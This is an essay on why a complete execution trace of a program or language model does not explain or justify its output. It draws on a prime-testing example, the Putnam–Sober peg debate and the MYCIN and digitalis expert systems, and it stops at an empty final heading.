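# Why a complete execution trace is not an account of why a conclusion holds

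## A record of steps, an explanation and a justification

An execution trace records every step a system took to produce one output. An overseer is the person or program that must decide whether to rely on that output. An overseer can have a complete trace and still be unable to say why the output is right, even though such a trace can look like the best possible evidence. AI researchers constantly face this problem, because they can record every number inside a modern AI model and still struggle to explain its answers. The same problem occurs in very small programs, where it is easier to see.

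A program that tests whether a number is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself, is given 8,051. It divides 8,051 by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on until a division leaves no remainder. That happens at 83, and the program prints "not prime". Its trace contains 82 divisions. The 81 failed ones are needed to show that 83 is the smallest factor above 1, but they don't help show that 8,051 is not prime. The last division is enough to show that, because 8,051 ÷ 83 is exactly 97. Anyone who doubts the program can check its answer without the trace by multiplying 83 by 97.

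That multiplication settles the matter without giving much sense of why the number factors. There is a neat reason. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls meeting 8,051 in a school mathematics contest around 1960, with five minutes to factor it and no pocket calculator. He was sure he could try every divisor up to about 90 in the time, but he spent a couple of minutes looking for something cleverer, started dividing too late and missed the problem. The clever route begins at 8,100, which is 90²:

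8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

The number falls short of a square by exactly another square, so its factors lie seven below and seven above 90.

### Three questions about one output

An overseer looking at the words "not prime" might want to know any of these things:

- The production question: what steps led to this output?
- The behaviour question: why does the system give this output here, and what would it do on other inputs?
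- The correctness question: why is the output true (or, if the system acts, why is the action acceptable)?

The trace shows in full how the program produced its output, but it shows little about how the program would behave on other inputs. Suppose two versions of the program take their divisors from a stored list, stop at the first divisor that works, and print "prime" if the list runs out. One list runs from 2 to 1,000 and the other from 2 to 83. On 8,051, both versions perform the same 82 divisions and leave identical traces, because both stop at 83. On 7,921, which is 89 × 89, the version with the longer list finds 89, but the other runs out of divisors and wrongly prints "prime".

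An auditor holding only the 8,051 traces could not have told the two versions apart. Testing might not have helped either. Every non-prime below 7,921 has a factor of 83 or less, so the short-list version gives the right answer for all 7,837 numbers from 84 to 7,920 before its first mistake. Someone who has read the short list can predict that mistake and explain it fully, and so has a good answer to the behaviour question even though the output is wrong.

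Whether an answer is correct also doesn't depend on how it was produced. The factors 83 and 97 of 8,051 are correct whether they came from 82 divisions, from the contest trick or from a lucky guess. Pomerance makes a similar point about factoring in general, that people get by quite well without a proof that a method always works, because anyone can check a factor it produces. The method still greatly affects how long the search takes. Searching for a difference of squares, an approach that goes back to Fermat, factors 8,051 on the first attempt. On 8,049, which is 3 × 2,683, it would have to try 1,254 squares, while plain division succeeds at 3. Every odd non-prime is a difference of squares, but the search is quick only when two factors lie close to the square root, and few numbers have such factors.

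The trace does contain a justification for "not prime", meaning reasons that support the truth of the output whether or not they produced it. The justification is the last line, but a reader can recognise it as one only by already knowing that a single factor is enough to show that a number is not prime. If the input had been 8,053, which is prime, no single line would have justified the output. The reader would have needed all 24 divisions by the primes up to 89, plus the fact that a non-prime number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Even a complete trace does not include that fact.

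### What a language model's trace contains

A neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers into another in a series of stages, or layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed numbers, called weights, adds up the products and puts the sums through a simple function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The results, called activations, go on to the next layer. Training software sets the weights by starting with random ones, running the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights to bring the output closer to the desired one. This leaves no written rule to consult afterwards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers typically do not know how their models perform a given task.

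A language model is a neural network that works on text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. The network uses these lists to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It produces a long answer by repeating this process many times.

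Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a current example. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose dimensions are listed on the *Kimi K3* download page. The model has 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers, and each token passes between layers as a list of 7,168 numbers. Nearly every layer contains 896 small sub-networks, or "experts", but uses only 16 per token, so processing each token uses about 104 billion weights.

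Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GC-MoE K3*, spell out the arithmetic in the expert part of a layer. A patient person could do any single step by hand. The computer scores all 896 experts for the token and keeps the top 16. It shrinks the token's list of 7,168 numbers to 3,584 and feeds that to the chosen experts. It adds up their outputs, weighted in proportion to their scores, then rescales the sum and expands it back to 7,168 numbers. Finally, it adds the output of two further experts that every token uses. A separate part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens.

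A complete trace of one answer would include the question, the weights, the activations at every layer for every token, the arithmetic connecting them and the random draws used to pick the tokens. It would also have to identify the software, because the same weights and question can give slightly different activations in different programs. For example, Li and colleagues multiply each expert's output by its score at the end of the calculation, while the programs they compare theirs with apply the score earlier, before a rounding step. The order makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can change the result when the computer rounds.

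How big is all this? How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, has rules of thumb for the transformer, the standard design for language models. Producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active weight. The number of intermediate results is roughly 20 times the width times the number of layers. For Kimi K3 that gives:

2 × 104 billion ≈ 208 billion operations per token

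20 × 7,168 × 93 ≈ 13.3 million activations per token

At two bytes each, the activations fill about 27 megabytes. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that models that write out their working before answering use hundreds of tokens on it even for simple knowledge questions. A 500-token answer, including the working, would involve about 104 trillion operations and 13 gigabytes of activations, on top of about 1.5 terabytes of weights. These figures are rough because Kimi K3 departs from the standard design in several ways and the estimate leaves out the computation needed to read the question and look back over earlier tokens. A person checking one operation per second would need less than a minute and a half for the 82 divisions and about 3.3 million years for the language model's answer.

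Storing a complete trace is inconvenient, but laboratories can do it. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data (110 million gigabytes) while building tools for studying the insides of its open Gemma 3 models. The largest of these models has about a hundredth as many weights as Kimi K3. When Google DeepMind announced the tools, it still called the decision processes of large language models "largely opaque".

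Secrecy is not the obstacle either, at least for models like this one. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reported in November that Moonshot had released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called the world's largest open-source model by number of parameters (roughly, weights). Anyone with the hardware can download the model, run it and record everything. The companies behind the strongest proprietary models keep their weights private, which is a barrier for outsiders, but their own engineers can see the weights and have the same trouble explaining what the models do.

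Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare these researchers to a physicist who knows every particle and force, and can measure and move each atom at will. The physicist's observations are exact and the experiments repeat perfectly, yet understanding "remains elusive". Ayonrinde and Jaburi then borrow three levels of description from the vision scientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. In their view, we know essentially everything about a neural network's implementation, but we lack understanding of its goal and algorithm.

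A list of the prime-testing program's 82 divisions is easy to follow because it is written at the level of the algorithm, and most readers will recognise trial division within a few lines. A trace of the same run as electrical switching inside the chip would be just as complete, but almost nobody would recognise anything in it. An engineer could still look up the algorithm in the program's source code. A neural network has no source code of that kind, so researchers have to work the algorithm out from the numbers, if there is a tidy one to find.

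### Faithful, plausible and sound

Since nobody can read the raw trace, overseers mostly deal with explanations, which are short accounts, in words or diagrams, of why the system did what it did. An explanation can be good in one respect and bad in another. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. Logicians call an argument sound if its premises are true and its steps follow.

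The prime-testing program could print an explanation next to its result, such as "8,051 is 90² − 7², so it factors." Most readers would find this plausible, and the argument is sound, but it is unfaithful because the program never squared anything. The program could instead print "17 divides 51, and 8,051 ends in 51, so 17 divides 8,051." A reader in a hurry might accept this, and "not prime" is the right verdict, but the argument is unsound because 17 does not divide 8,051. For 7,921, the short-list program could print "No number from 2 to 83 divides it, so it is prime." This explanation is faithful to what the program did, but it is unsound.

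Plausibility is the easiest of these properties to measure, because researchers can ask people. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) makes this point and adds that the result depends on what those people already know and on their biases. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility independently of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful, so a high score in a user survey does not establish either.

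Faithfulness is harder to define, partly because people use the word for two things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it predicts the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. If a program uses trial division, explaining it as Fermat's search for squares gives the right verdict on every odd number but gets every step wrong. That explanation may be good enough for someone who only wants to predict verdicts, but it would mislead anyone trying to work out how long the program will take or where to look for a bug.

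Some evidence can justify an output without being faithful to how the output was produced. A certificate is evidence supplied with an output that lets a simple checker confirm the output is correct. For example, the pair 83 and 97 is a certificate for "8,051 is not prime". The checker multiplies the two numbers and compares the result with 8,051, regardless of how the numbers were found. Software engineers have built working systems on this idea, such as proof-carrying code.

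### Who is overseeing, and what they need

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that whether faithfulness or plausibility matters more depends on the use, and the same is true of certificates and traces. A user with a single answer mostly wants to know whether it is correct. A certificate would settle that, and so would a sound argument the user can follow. Without either, users tend to rely on the program's track record. This is reasonable for a pocket calculator, but the short-list program also made no errors up to 7,920.

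An auditor who must approve a system before thousands of people use it needs to know how the system behaves on inputs nobody has tried yet, and a certificate for one output is little help with that.

A regulator investigating a decision that harmed someone may need to know whether the stated reason was the real one, so the explanation must be faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* warns that where faithfulness has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. It can be worse than no explanation because it can lead the regulator to end an inquiry that should have continued.

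A natural language autoencoder, a recent technique, uses two adapted copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding it closely. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that success shows only that the description identifies the activation. Similarly, a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its plot. They fear that a regulator who has read about a model's "true thoughts" in the press will treat such descriptions as testimony, or their absence as exoneration.

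The descriptions do bear on what the model writes. When researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in one of them and fed the resulting difference back in, the model ended its line of verse on "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld grant that the internal state in a similar experiment has a causal connection to the model's choice. They say it remains open whether that state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or something else, which seems to be what a regulator would want to know.

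Finally, an overseer can be a checking program, and plausibility plays no part in its check. The program needs a certificate in a fixed format and a specification, which is a precise statement of what counts as correct or safe. For 8,051, the specification is simply to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. For medical advice or a loan decision, it is far from obvious what the specification would be or who should get to write it.

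## The square peg and the round hole: what philosophers say a full record leaves out

Long before neural networks made the question urgent, philosophers were arguing about whether a complete low-level record explains anything. Their standard example comes from Hilary Putnam's *Philosophy and our mental life* (1975), which argues that the old question of whether people consist of matter or "soul-stuff" rests on false assumptions. Putnam thought that what a thing is made of often doesn't explain what it does, and he illustrated this with a peg and a board.

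A board has a round hole 1 inch across and a square hole 1 inch on each side. Why does a cube-shaped peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch go through the square hole but not the round one?

One answer starts from the position and speed of every particle in the peg and the board, adds the forces between them, and calculates where they all go. If the peg is wooden, it has something like 6 × 10²³ atoms. However someone pushed the peg, the calculation would end with it still on the near side of the round hole. The other answer is that the peg and the board are rigid and the peg is too wide:

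diagonal of one face = 15/16 × √2 ≈ 1.33 inches, which is more than 1 inch.

Tilting the peg doesn't help, because its centre would still have to pass through the hole, and any flat slice through the centre of a cube has opposite corners at least a face diagonal apart.

Putnam thought the second answer explains what happens. He didn't mind whether people called the particle account a "terrible" explanation or no explanation at all. In a 1973 version of the argument, which Lugg discusses in *Putnam on reductionism* (1974), he argued that an explanation must bring out the relevant features of a situation and not bury them in irrelevant information. So the particle description might let someone deduce what the peg does without explaining it.

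By 1975 Putnam wanted a more objective standard for explanations than how easy they are for readers to follow. Sober (1999) reports in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* that Putnam considered an explanation better if it is more general, survives small changes in its assumptions, and brings out laws. The geometric account covers both oak and brass pegs, while the particle calculation covers only one arrangement of atoms and has to be redone if the peg warms slightly.

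### Sober's reply

Lugg had already suggested that someone could hold that every such deduction explains, and that Putnam was describing a special kind of explanation, the revealing kind. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, worked out a similar reply in much more detail, arguing that "there is a difference between explaining too much and not explaining at all." In his example, someone says that the peg goes through one hole and not the other because it is green. That is a mistake, since the colour has no causal role. The particle account is long and tedious, but it does describe the causes.

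A defender of Putnam might answer that the particles are as irrelevant as the paint. The peg would still have gone through only the square hole if it had been red, or if it had been made of different particles but had the same dimensions. Sober then reverses the test and asks whether the result would have changed if the dimensions had been different but every particle had been exactly as it was. Nobody can say, because that situation is impossible. The test therefore can't show that the dimensions caused the result and the particles didn't.

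Sober grants, at least for the sake of argument, that the geometric account is more general, but he denies that this makes it objectively better. He calls the choice between the two accounts a matter of taste. Scientists want depth as well as breadth, and many would find it more illuminating to learn that different physical processes produce the same result in an oak peg and a brass peg.

His most persuasive example is about smoking. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, one more dangerous than the other, and that they tend to cause different tumours needing different treatments. "She smoked" is the more general explanation of a patient's cancer, but her oncologist would rather know which carcinogen she inhaled. This shows that the more general explanation isn't always better. But it gives less support to the particle account of the peg, because naming one carcinogen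 picks out a small, well-chosen part of the chemistry, whereas the particle account is more like a list of every molecule in the smoke.

Sober also noticed a footnote in which Putnam said he would reject the low-level account of the mind even if minds could only be made of the usual biological material. The high-level and low-level descriptions would then apply to exactly the same creatures, so greater generality couldn't make the high-level one better. Putnam seems to have wanted a notion of relevance that doesn't reduce to generality, and Sober found it unclear what that would be. Several theories of explanation offer candidates.

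### Four theories of explanation, tried on the peg

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that a scientific explanation is a sound deductive argument with at least one general law among its premises. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives an example of such a law: gases expand when heated at constant pressure. If every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald, that would be a coincidence, not a law. Both accounts of the peg can meet Hempel's standard. As Lugg points out, the particle account needs a description of how these particular particles happen to be arranged, as well as the laws of physics.

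The best-known objection involves a flagpole. Anyone can deduce the length of its shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines. They can use the same law to deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. The same problem arises with the peg. Someone who finds that it jams in a 1.32-inch round hole and passes through a 1.33-inch one can deduce that its sides are about 15/16 of an inch, but they are that long because somebody cut them that way.

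A neural network's trace largely meets Hempel's standard for an explanation. The input, the weights and the rules of arithmetic together entail the output, although the general premises are mathematical and not laws of nature. A trace even avoids the flagpole problem, because it records which numbers the computer calculated from which. But Sober, discussing Hempel's notion of an ideally complete explanation, suggests that it might have to include the small-scale story, which is all a trace supplies, as well as the large-scale story and an account of how the two connect.

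*Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) summarises Bas van Fraassen's theory, from around 1980, that an explanation answers a why-question, and that what counts as relevant depends on the context and on the alternatives the question sets against what happened. If someone asks why the peg went through the square hole rather than the round one, the answer is its diagonal. If they ask why it jammed in the round hole when the peg next to it went through, the answer is that the other peg was smaller. If they ask why it jammed rather than splintered, the strength of the wood matters, and a full answer might include fibres and molecules. If van Fraassen is right, Putnam and Sober are partly answering different questions, because particles are relevant to some questions about the peg and not to others.

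A trace doesn't identify which parts of a computation are relevant to a particular question. A language model's trace includes the scores of all the tokens the software could have picked, so an overseer can see that "yes" scored higher than "no" and by how much, but finding out why takes more work. To learn why the model approved one loan application and refused a similar one, the overseer would still have to sort through billions of differences between the two complete traces.

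In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), James Woodward replaces laws with relationships that continue to hold when someone intervenes. A good explanation lets people work out what would have happened if things had been different. If the peg were shaved down to 0.70 inches, it would go through the round hole, because the limit is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the hole were widened to 1.33 inches, the original peg would go through. Painting the peg would make no difference. The geometric account gives all these results at once, while the particle calculation must be redone for each. A trace likewise covers only the run that happened, although the weights in it let researchers change any number and run the network again.

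According to the survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, Woodward used to count it against a description of a cause if it drew distinctions that made no difference to the effect. The particle account of the peg fails that test badly, because countless arrangements of atoms give the same result. Woodward later dropped the requirement, which seems to imply that an explanation from fundamental physics is always best. He replies that nobody ever knows the exact physical configuration, so that explanation is never available in practice. This reply doesn't apply to neural networks, because their engineers have the exact value of every weight.

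A more useful idea for networks is conditional irrelevance, which Woodward (2018) treats as central in *Explanatory Autonomy*. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on his work, describes it as the case where low-level facts matter in general, but some of them stop mattering once the higher-level facts are known. The peg's atoms matter because a different arrangement of them could fail to form a rigid peg. But once someone knows that the peg is rigid and how big it is, knowing where each atom sits adds nothing about whether it will go through the hole. This kind of irrelevance is objective, and researchers can look for it in a network by searching for a few quantities that determine the output whatever the other recorded numbers are.

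Michael Strevens, in his 2008 book *Depth*, turns a similar idea into a procedure. He starts with a full causal account and removes or loosens every detail he can, as long as what remains still guarantees the result. For the peg, this removes the colour, the grain and the positions of the atoms. It also loosens the figure of 15/16, because any rigid cube with sides between about 0.71 and 1 inch would behave the same way. The details that remain are the ones that made the difference. On this view, a trace is the raw material for an explanation, and the explanation leaves most of it out.

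Experiments suggest that much of a complete trace can often be discarded. Attention weights are numbers that control how much a network draws on each part of its input, and many researchers had used them to explain outputs. Grimsley and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Serrano and Smith could sometimes set more than 90% of these weights to zero without affecting performance. Another team then showed that some of the tasks used in this debate were so easy that the networks hardly needed attention, so the figure doesn't hold for networks in general. Still, a complete trace can include numbers that make no difference to the answer.

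Removing detail can also go too far. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that following Woodward's account can lead us to prefer explanations so general that they are almost empty. She gives the example of a pigeon trained to peck at red things, which would also have pecked if someone had fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its brain. "It saw red, or got food, or was tickled, or was stimulated" is a more general explanation than "it saw red", but clearly a worse one. The equivalent for the peg would be "either it was too wide or somebody had nailed a plate over the hole." One proposed remedy is to prefer descriptions that pick out natural kinds of thing. For a peg, size and rigidity are obvious candidates. For the inside of a neural network, there is no agreed list, so someone has to choose the units before removing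 any detail.

### How someone reached a belief and what supports it

The peg dispute is about explaining something that everyone already accepts, but an overseer often doesn't yet know whether to accept the output. A distinction Hans Reichenbach drew in 1938 helps here. The context of discovery is how someone came to a belief, and the context of justification is what supports it. A carpenter might believe that the peg won't fit because he dreamt it, but he would need to measure the peg and the hole to find out whether he is right.

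A justification for believing something also need not explain why it is true. Watching the peg jam is excellent evidence that it jams, but doesn't explain why it does. Sober credits Hempel with observing that "why?" can be a request for evidence or for an explanation.

A trace is a perfect record of discovery, in Reichenbach's sense. It can also explain an event, such as a program printing "not prime", but that is different from explaining why 8,051 is not prime, or even supporting the claim that it isn't. The difference is easy to miss in trial division, because the successful division by 83 both causes the program to print "not prime" and proves that 8,051 is not prime. When a language model recommends a drug, the arithmetic explains why the model produced those words, but no line of it establishes whether the drug works in patients. Mathematicians face a related problem, since even a correct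 proof can establish a theorem without seeming to explain it.

### Scoring a network's trace

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a network's trace on an input its "straightforward explanation" and point out that it is a formal proof that the network turns that input into that output. They also count it as a valid explanation because it meets their four conditions: it describes the model and not the software around it, it refers to real parts of the model, it gives a causal chain without gaps, and tests could refute it.

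A valid explanation can still be a poor one. They judge quality by a list of "explanatory virtues" drawn from several philosophers of science, including Hempel, Thomas Kuhn and David Deutsch. The table shows how they rate the trace on each one.

| Virtue | What it requires | Does the trace have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-mechanistic | A step-by-step causal account | Yes |
| Accuracy | A good fit to the data in hand | Yes |
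| Descriptiveness | A good fit to each data point on its own | Yes |
| Precision | Predictions that rule a lot out | Yes |
| Power | Predictions that rule a lot out for each data point on its own | Yes |
| Falsifiability | Predictions that a test could refute | Yes |
| Consistency | No contradictions | Yes |
| Priors | Attention to background knowledge | It makes no reference to any |
| Co-explanation | Accounting for several observations together | No, it treats each input separately |
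| Unification | Predictions that connect different observations | No, for the same reason |
| Simplicity | A short or compressed account | No, it compresses nothing |
| Fruitfulness | Success on data nobody had when making the explanation | No, it makes no new predictions |
| Hard to vary | No easy changes that leave it just as good | No, small changes to single weights rarely matter |
| Nomological | Appeal to general laws or principles | No |

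The trace has seven of the fourteen virtues, mostly because it leaves nothing out. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary matter most, and it has none of those. (Their closing sentence blames only simplicity.)

A trace is not hard to vary under their definition. They score an explanation by the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity, and call it hard to vary if no small edit improves the score. Rounding off a single weight in a trace makes the account slightly shorter, and it usually fits just as well, so the score goes up.

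Two other verdicts are less secure. They define co-explanation as

log [ P(all the data together) ÷ (P(first data point) × P(second) × … × P(last)) ],

where each P is the probability of the data according to the explanation. A trace gives every output it covers a probability of 1, so its score is log 1, or zero. But the rule that rigid cubes with sides over 0.71 inches jam in a 1-inch round hole also gives every result a probability of 1, and it also scores zero. The formula can't tell a pile of separate certainties from one law that covers them all, which is exactly the difference this virtue is supposed to capture.

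Whether a trace is fruitful depends on what it includes. The recorded arithmetic of one run can't be used to predict the network's output on other inputs. If the trace includes the weights, anyone with a computer can run the network on a new input and predict its output exactly. But finding problems this way can be slow, as it would be with the short-list prime program.

### Do these virtues beg the question against Sober?

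Sober could accept nearly every line of the table and still ask why an account everyone knows is true should be judged worse for being less simple. He thinks unification matters when people are deciding what to believe, because a unified theory often predicts better than a disunified one that fits the data about equally well. Once people accept both as true, he sees no objective reason to prefer the unified one.

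Ayonrinde and Jaburi justify their virtues as signs of truth that help researchers choose between competing explanations. That makes sense for the case they open with, where two research groups proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model. At most one can be right, so researchers need evidence of truth. But a trace doesn't need signs of truth, because by their own account it is a proof. It also doesn't compete with a correct higher-level account of the same network, because both can be true. Their argument for the virtues therefore doesn't apply to the case Sober was discussing, though I would not say that they beg the question against him.

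Ayonrinde and Jaburi also object that the trace isn't "very concise or illuminating". This objection is about usefulness, and it brings them closer to Sober than the scoring suggests. In their companion paper, they say that the best explanation depends on which concepts the reader already has and on what the reader wants to do with the explanation. Someone who wants to make a crude change to a model needs less detail than someone who has to guarantee how it will behave.

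But "taste" seems too weak a word for this. People can choose their own goals, but whether an explanation helps with a given goal is a matter of fact. An auditor who wants to know where the short-list program will fail gets no help from its divisions on 8,051 and needs only one sentence: the program wrongly classifies any product of two or more primes above 83 as prime. An engineer looking for a rounding error in a language model needs the trace instead.

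## Medical advice programs that could list their rules but not defend them

In the 1970s, computer scientists began building expert systems, programs that apply knowledge collected from human specialists, and several gave medical advice. Doctors scrutinise such advice closely because they are responsible for what they do with it. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that 200 physicians surveyed by the developers of one such program rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a system they would accept. The programs could already list the steps they had taken, but their developers gradually realised that this answered only some of the doctors' questions.

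### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN, developed at Stanford, helped doctors identify the bacteria behind an infection and choose antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules. To reach a conclusion, MYCIN looked for rules that could establish it, then for rules that could establish those rules' conditions, and so on, asking the doctor for facts along the way.

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP code, and the team realised that doctors might find an English version useful. Randall Davis then expanded the command into two, WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the mechanism. The rules used only about 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so MYCIN could translate any rule by filling in the blanks. It also kept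 a "history tree" of the goals it had pursued, the rules it had tried and whether each rule had succeeded.

In one session, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN replied that it was trying to determine the organism's category. It had already established that the organism was rod-shaped, could grow with or without oxygen, and was "gram-negative", which is the result of a staining test. If the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, Rule 037 would give strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. A second WHY showed that MYCIN needed the category to identify the organism. The doctor also used HOW to ask how MYCIN had established earlier findings. For the point about oxygen, it cited Rule 027. For the staining result, it replied "You said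 so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered.

These answers are faithful, because MYCIN built them from the rules it had used, and they answer the production question well. But a doctor could use WHY only to find out which rule needed a fact and what that rule was for, not why catching an infection outside hospital points to that family of bacteria. Some of the true answers would also have had nothing to do with medicine, since MYCIN often asked one question before another only because someone had entered the rules in that order.

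### A reduction factor of 0.75

The Digitalis Therapy Advisor, developed at MIT, recommended doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat. Gorry, Silverman and Pauker, in *Capturing clinical expertise*, describe building the program from a study of how experienced cardiologists gave the drug. The toxic dose is not much larger than the useful one, and some patients are unusually sensitive to the drug, so the program lowered the dose for patients with conditions that seemed to increase sensitivity.

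Swartout (1977), in *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations*, added a facility that described the program's methods in English, both in general and as applied in a particular session. Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, reproduces some of the results four years later. For high blood calcium, the explanation amounts to this:

- Check whether the calcium level is above 10 or the patient is receiving calcium intravenously.
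- If so, set the "factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75 and add hypercalcemia to the "reasons of reduction".
- If not, set the factor to 1.00 and remove hypercalcemia from the reasons.

The list called "reasons" contains only the word "hypercalcemia", which means high blood calcium, so a doctor can't learn from it why high calcium should lower the dose.

The medical reason is that one small area of the heart normally sets its rhythm, and digitalis makes other areas more likely to take over. High calcium also increases this tendency, which doctors call automaticity. When several areas set the pace at once, the heart is more likely to go into a dangerous rhythm such as ventricular fibrillation. The program contained none of this information and could work out the dose without it.

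Knowing the reason also lets doctors check it. *Management of hyperkalemia*, a 2025 review, still advises caution when giving calcium to patients on digitalis. But *Management of hyperkalemia in the acutely ill patient*, from 2019, reports that calcium made digoxin, a form of digitalis, more toxic in animals only at unnaturally high concentrations, and that human studies didn't find the feared effect. In one of those studies, Levine and colleagues reviewed 161 past patients with digoxin toxicity, 23 of whom had received calcium. None of the 23 developed a significant rhythm disturbance in the first hour, according to a summary from the University of Maryland School of Medicine. The group was small, and a short emergency treatment may not have the same effect as long-standing high calcium. Still, knowing the reason lets a doctor find and weigh this evidence, which the instruction "Set the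 factor to 0.75" doesn't help with.

The program's traces could also be hard to follow. When a patient had myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, the trace reported that the program had:

1. added myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions";
2. removed it from the "degradable conditions";
3. set its reduction factor to 0.67;
4. added it to the "reasons of reduction".

Three of these four steps are record keeping, so that the program could later report why it had reduced the dose. A doctor would do all three without thinking. The trace contains no plain statement that the program is about to lower the dose.

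In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows use the program while he taped their questions and answered them himself. One asked how the program had calculated its target for the amount of digitalis in the body, which looked low. The program could answer questions like that. Another read the recommendations and asked, "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" Swartout explained that the patient was due to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program couldn't have given that answer. A third person was unsure how to answer the program's question about whether kidney function was stable, because the patient's kidneys were working abnormally but steadily. Swartout didn't analyse the transcripts formally, so they don't show how common each kind of question was.

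### The reasons stayed with the programmer

Swartout compared the program to a cake recipe, which a cook can follow successfully without knowing what the baking powder does. Similarly, the programmers used their knowledge of calcium and the heart to decide what the code should do, but they wrote down only the decision because the program worked without the reason. Translating the code or the trace into better English couldn't supply the reason, because neither contained it.

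The programmers could have written an explanation beside each step for the computer to display on request. Swartout saw several problems with this. For example, somebody might later change the code and forget to change the text, leaving a plausible explanation that no longer described what the program did.

Swartout (1983) describes a more ambitious remedy, a five-part system called XPLAIN. He gave it enough medical knowledge to write the advice program itself and had it record how it did so.

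The domain model contains facts, mostly about causes, of the kind that medical students learn in lectures:

increased digitalis → increased automaticity → ventricular fibrillation

increased calcium → increased automaticity

decreased potassium → increased automaticity

These facts don't include instructions for treating a patient. The domain principles supply general methods. One principle has the goal of anticipating a drug's toxicity. The pattern to look for, which Swartout calls the domain rationale, is a finding that can cause a dangerous change that the drug can also cause. The method is to reduce the dose if the patient has the finding and otherwise leave it alone. The principle doesn't mention calcium or digitalis, so developers could reuse it for other drugs.

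The Writer is the automatic programmer. It starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and divides it into smaller goals, including anticipating toxicity. It finds the principle for anticipating toxicity and searches the domain model for findings that fit the principle's pattern. High calcium fits because it can lead to ventricular fibrillation by the same route as digitalis. Low potassium also fits. The Writer copies the principle's method once for each finding and fills in the details.

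The Writer then works out what the program should do if a patient has both conditions. It checks that neither condition causes the other, since the program might otherwise reduce the dose twice for one underlying problem, and that their effects add together. Both checks succeed, so it places one reduction after the other. Each reduction must multiply the dose by a number below 1, because repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose. The Writer keeps dividing goals until only basic operations such as arithmetic remain, which make up the finished program.

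The refinement structure is the tree of goals that the Writer leaves behind. It is also a trace, but it records how the Writer created the program, not how the program treated a patient.

The English generator uses this tree to answer questions. If a doctor types "why?" when the program prompts for the potassium level, the generator states the goal above the current step in the tree, translates the causal facts that matched the pattern, and then states the step itself. The doctor learns that the goal is to anticipate digitalis toxicity, that low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and that the program will therefore reduce the dose if potassium is low. Labels on the steps let the generator leave out record keeping when the reader is a doctor.

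Writing down the reasons exposed a medical error in a step that the old program's trace had reported accurately. The program treated myxedema as a sensitivity, like high calcium, but myxedema didn't meet the requirement that the effects add up. Swartout's group found in the medical literature that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. Myxedema therefore belonged in the part of the program that models how fast the drug leaves the body.

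XPLAIN still couldn't justify everything. In one example, a patient's calcium level is 13, which is above the new threshold of 11, and the program lowers the dose:

0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20.

The Writer prompted the developer for constants such as 0.8. A doctor could therefore find out why the program reduced the dose, but not why it reduced it by a fifth rather than the quarter the old program would have used. The explanations also stopped at the domain model, so XPLAIN could report that calcium increases automaticity but could not give evidence for it.

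### Why not give tetracycline to a young child?

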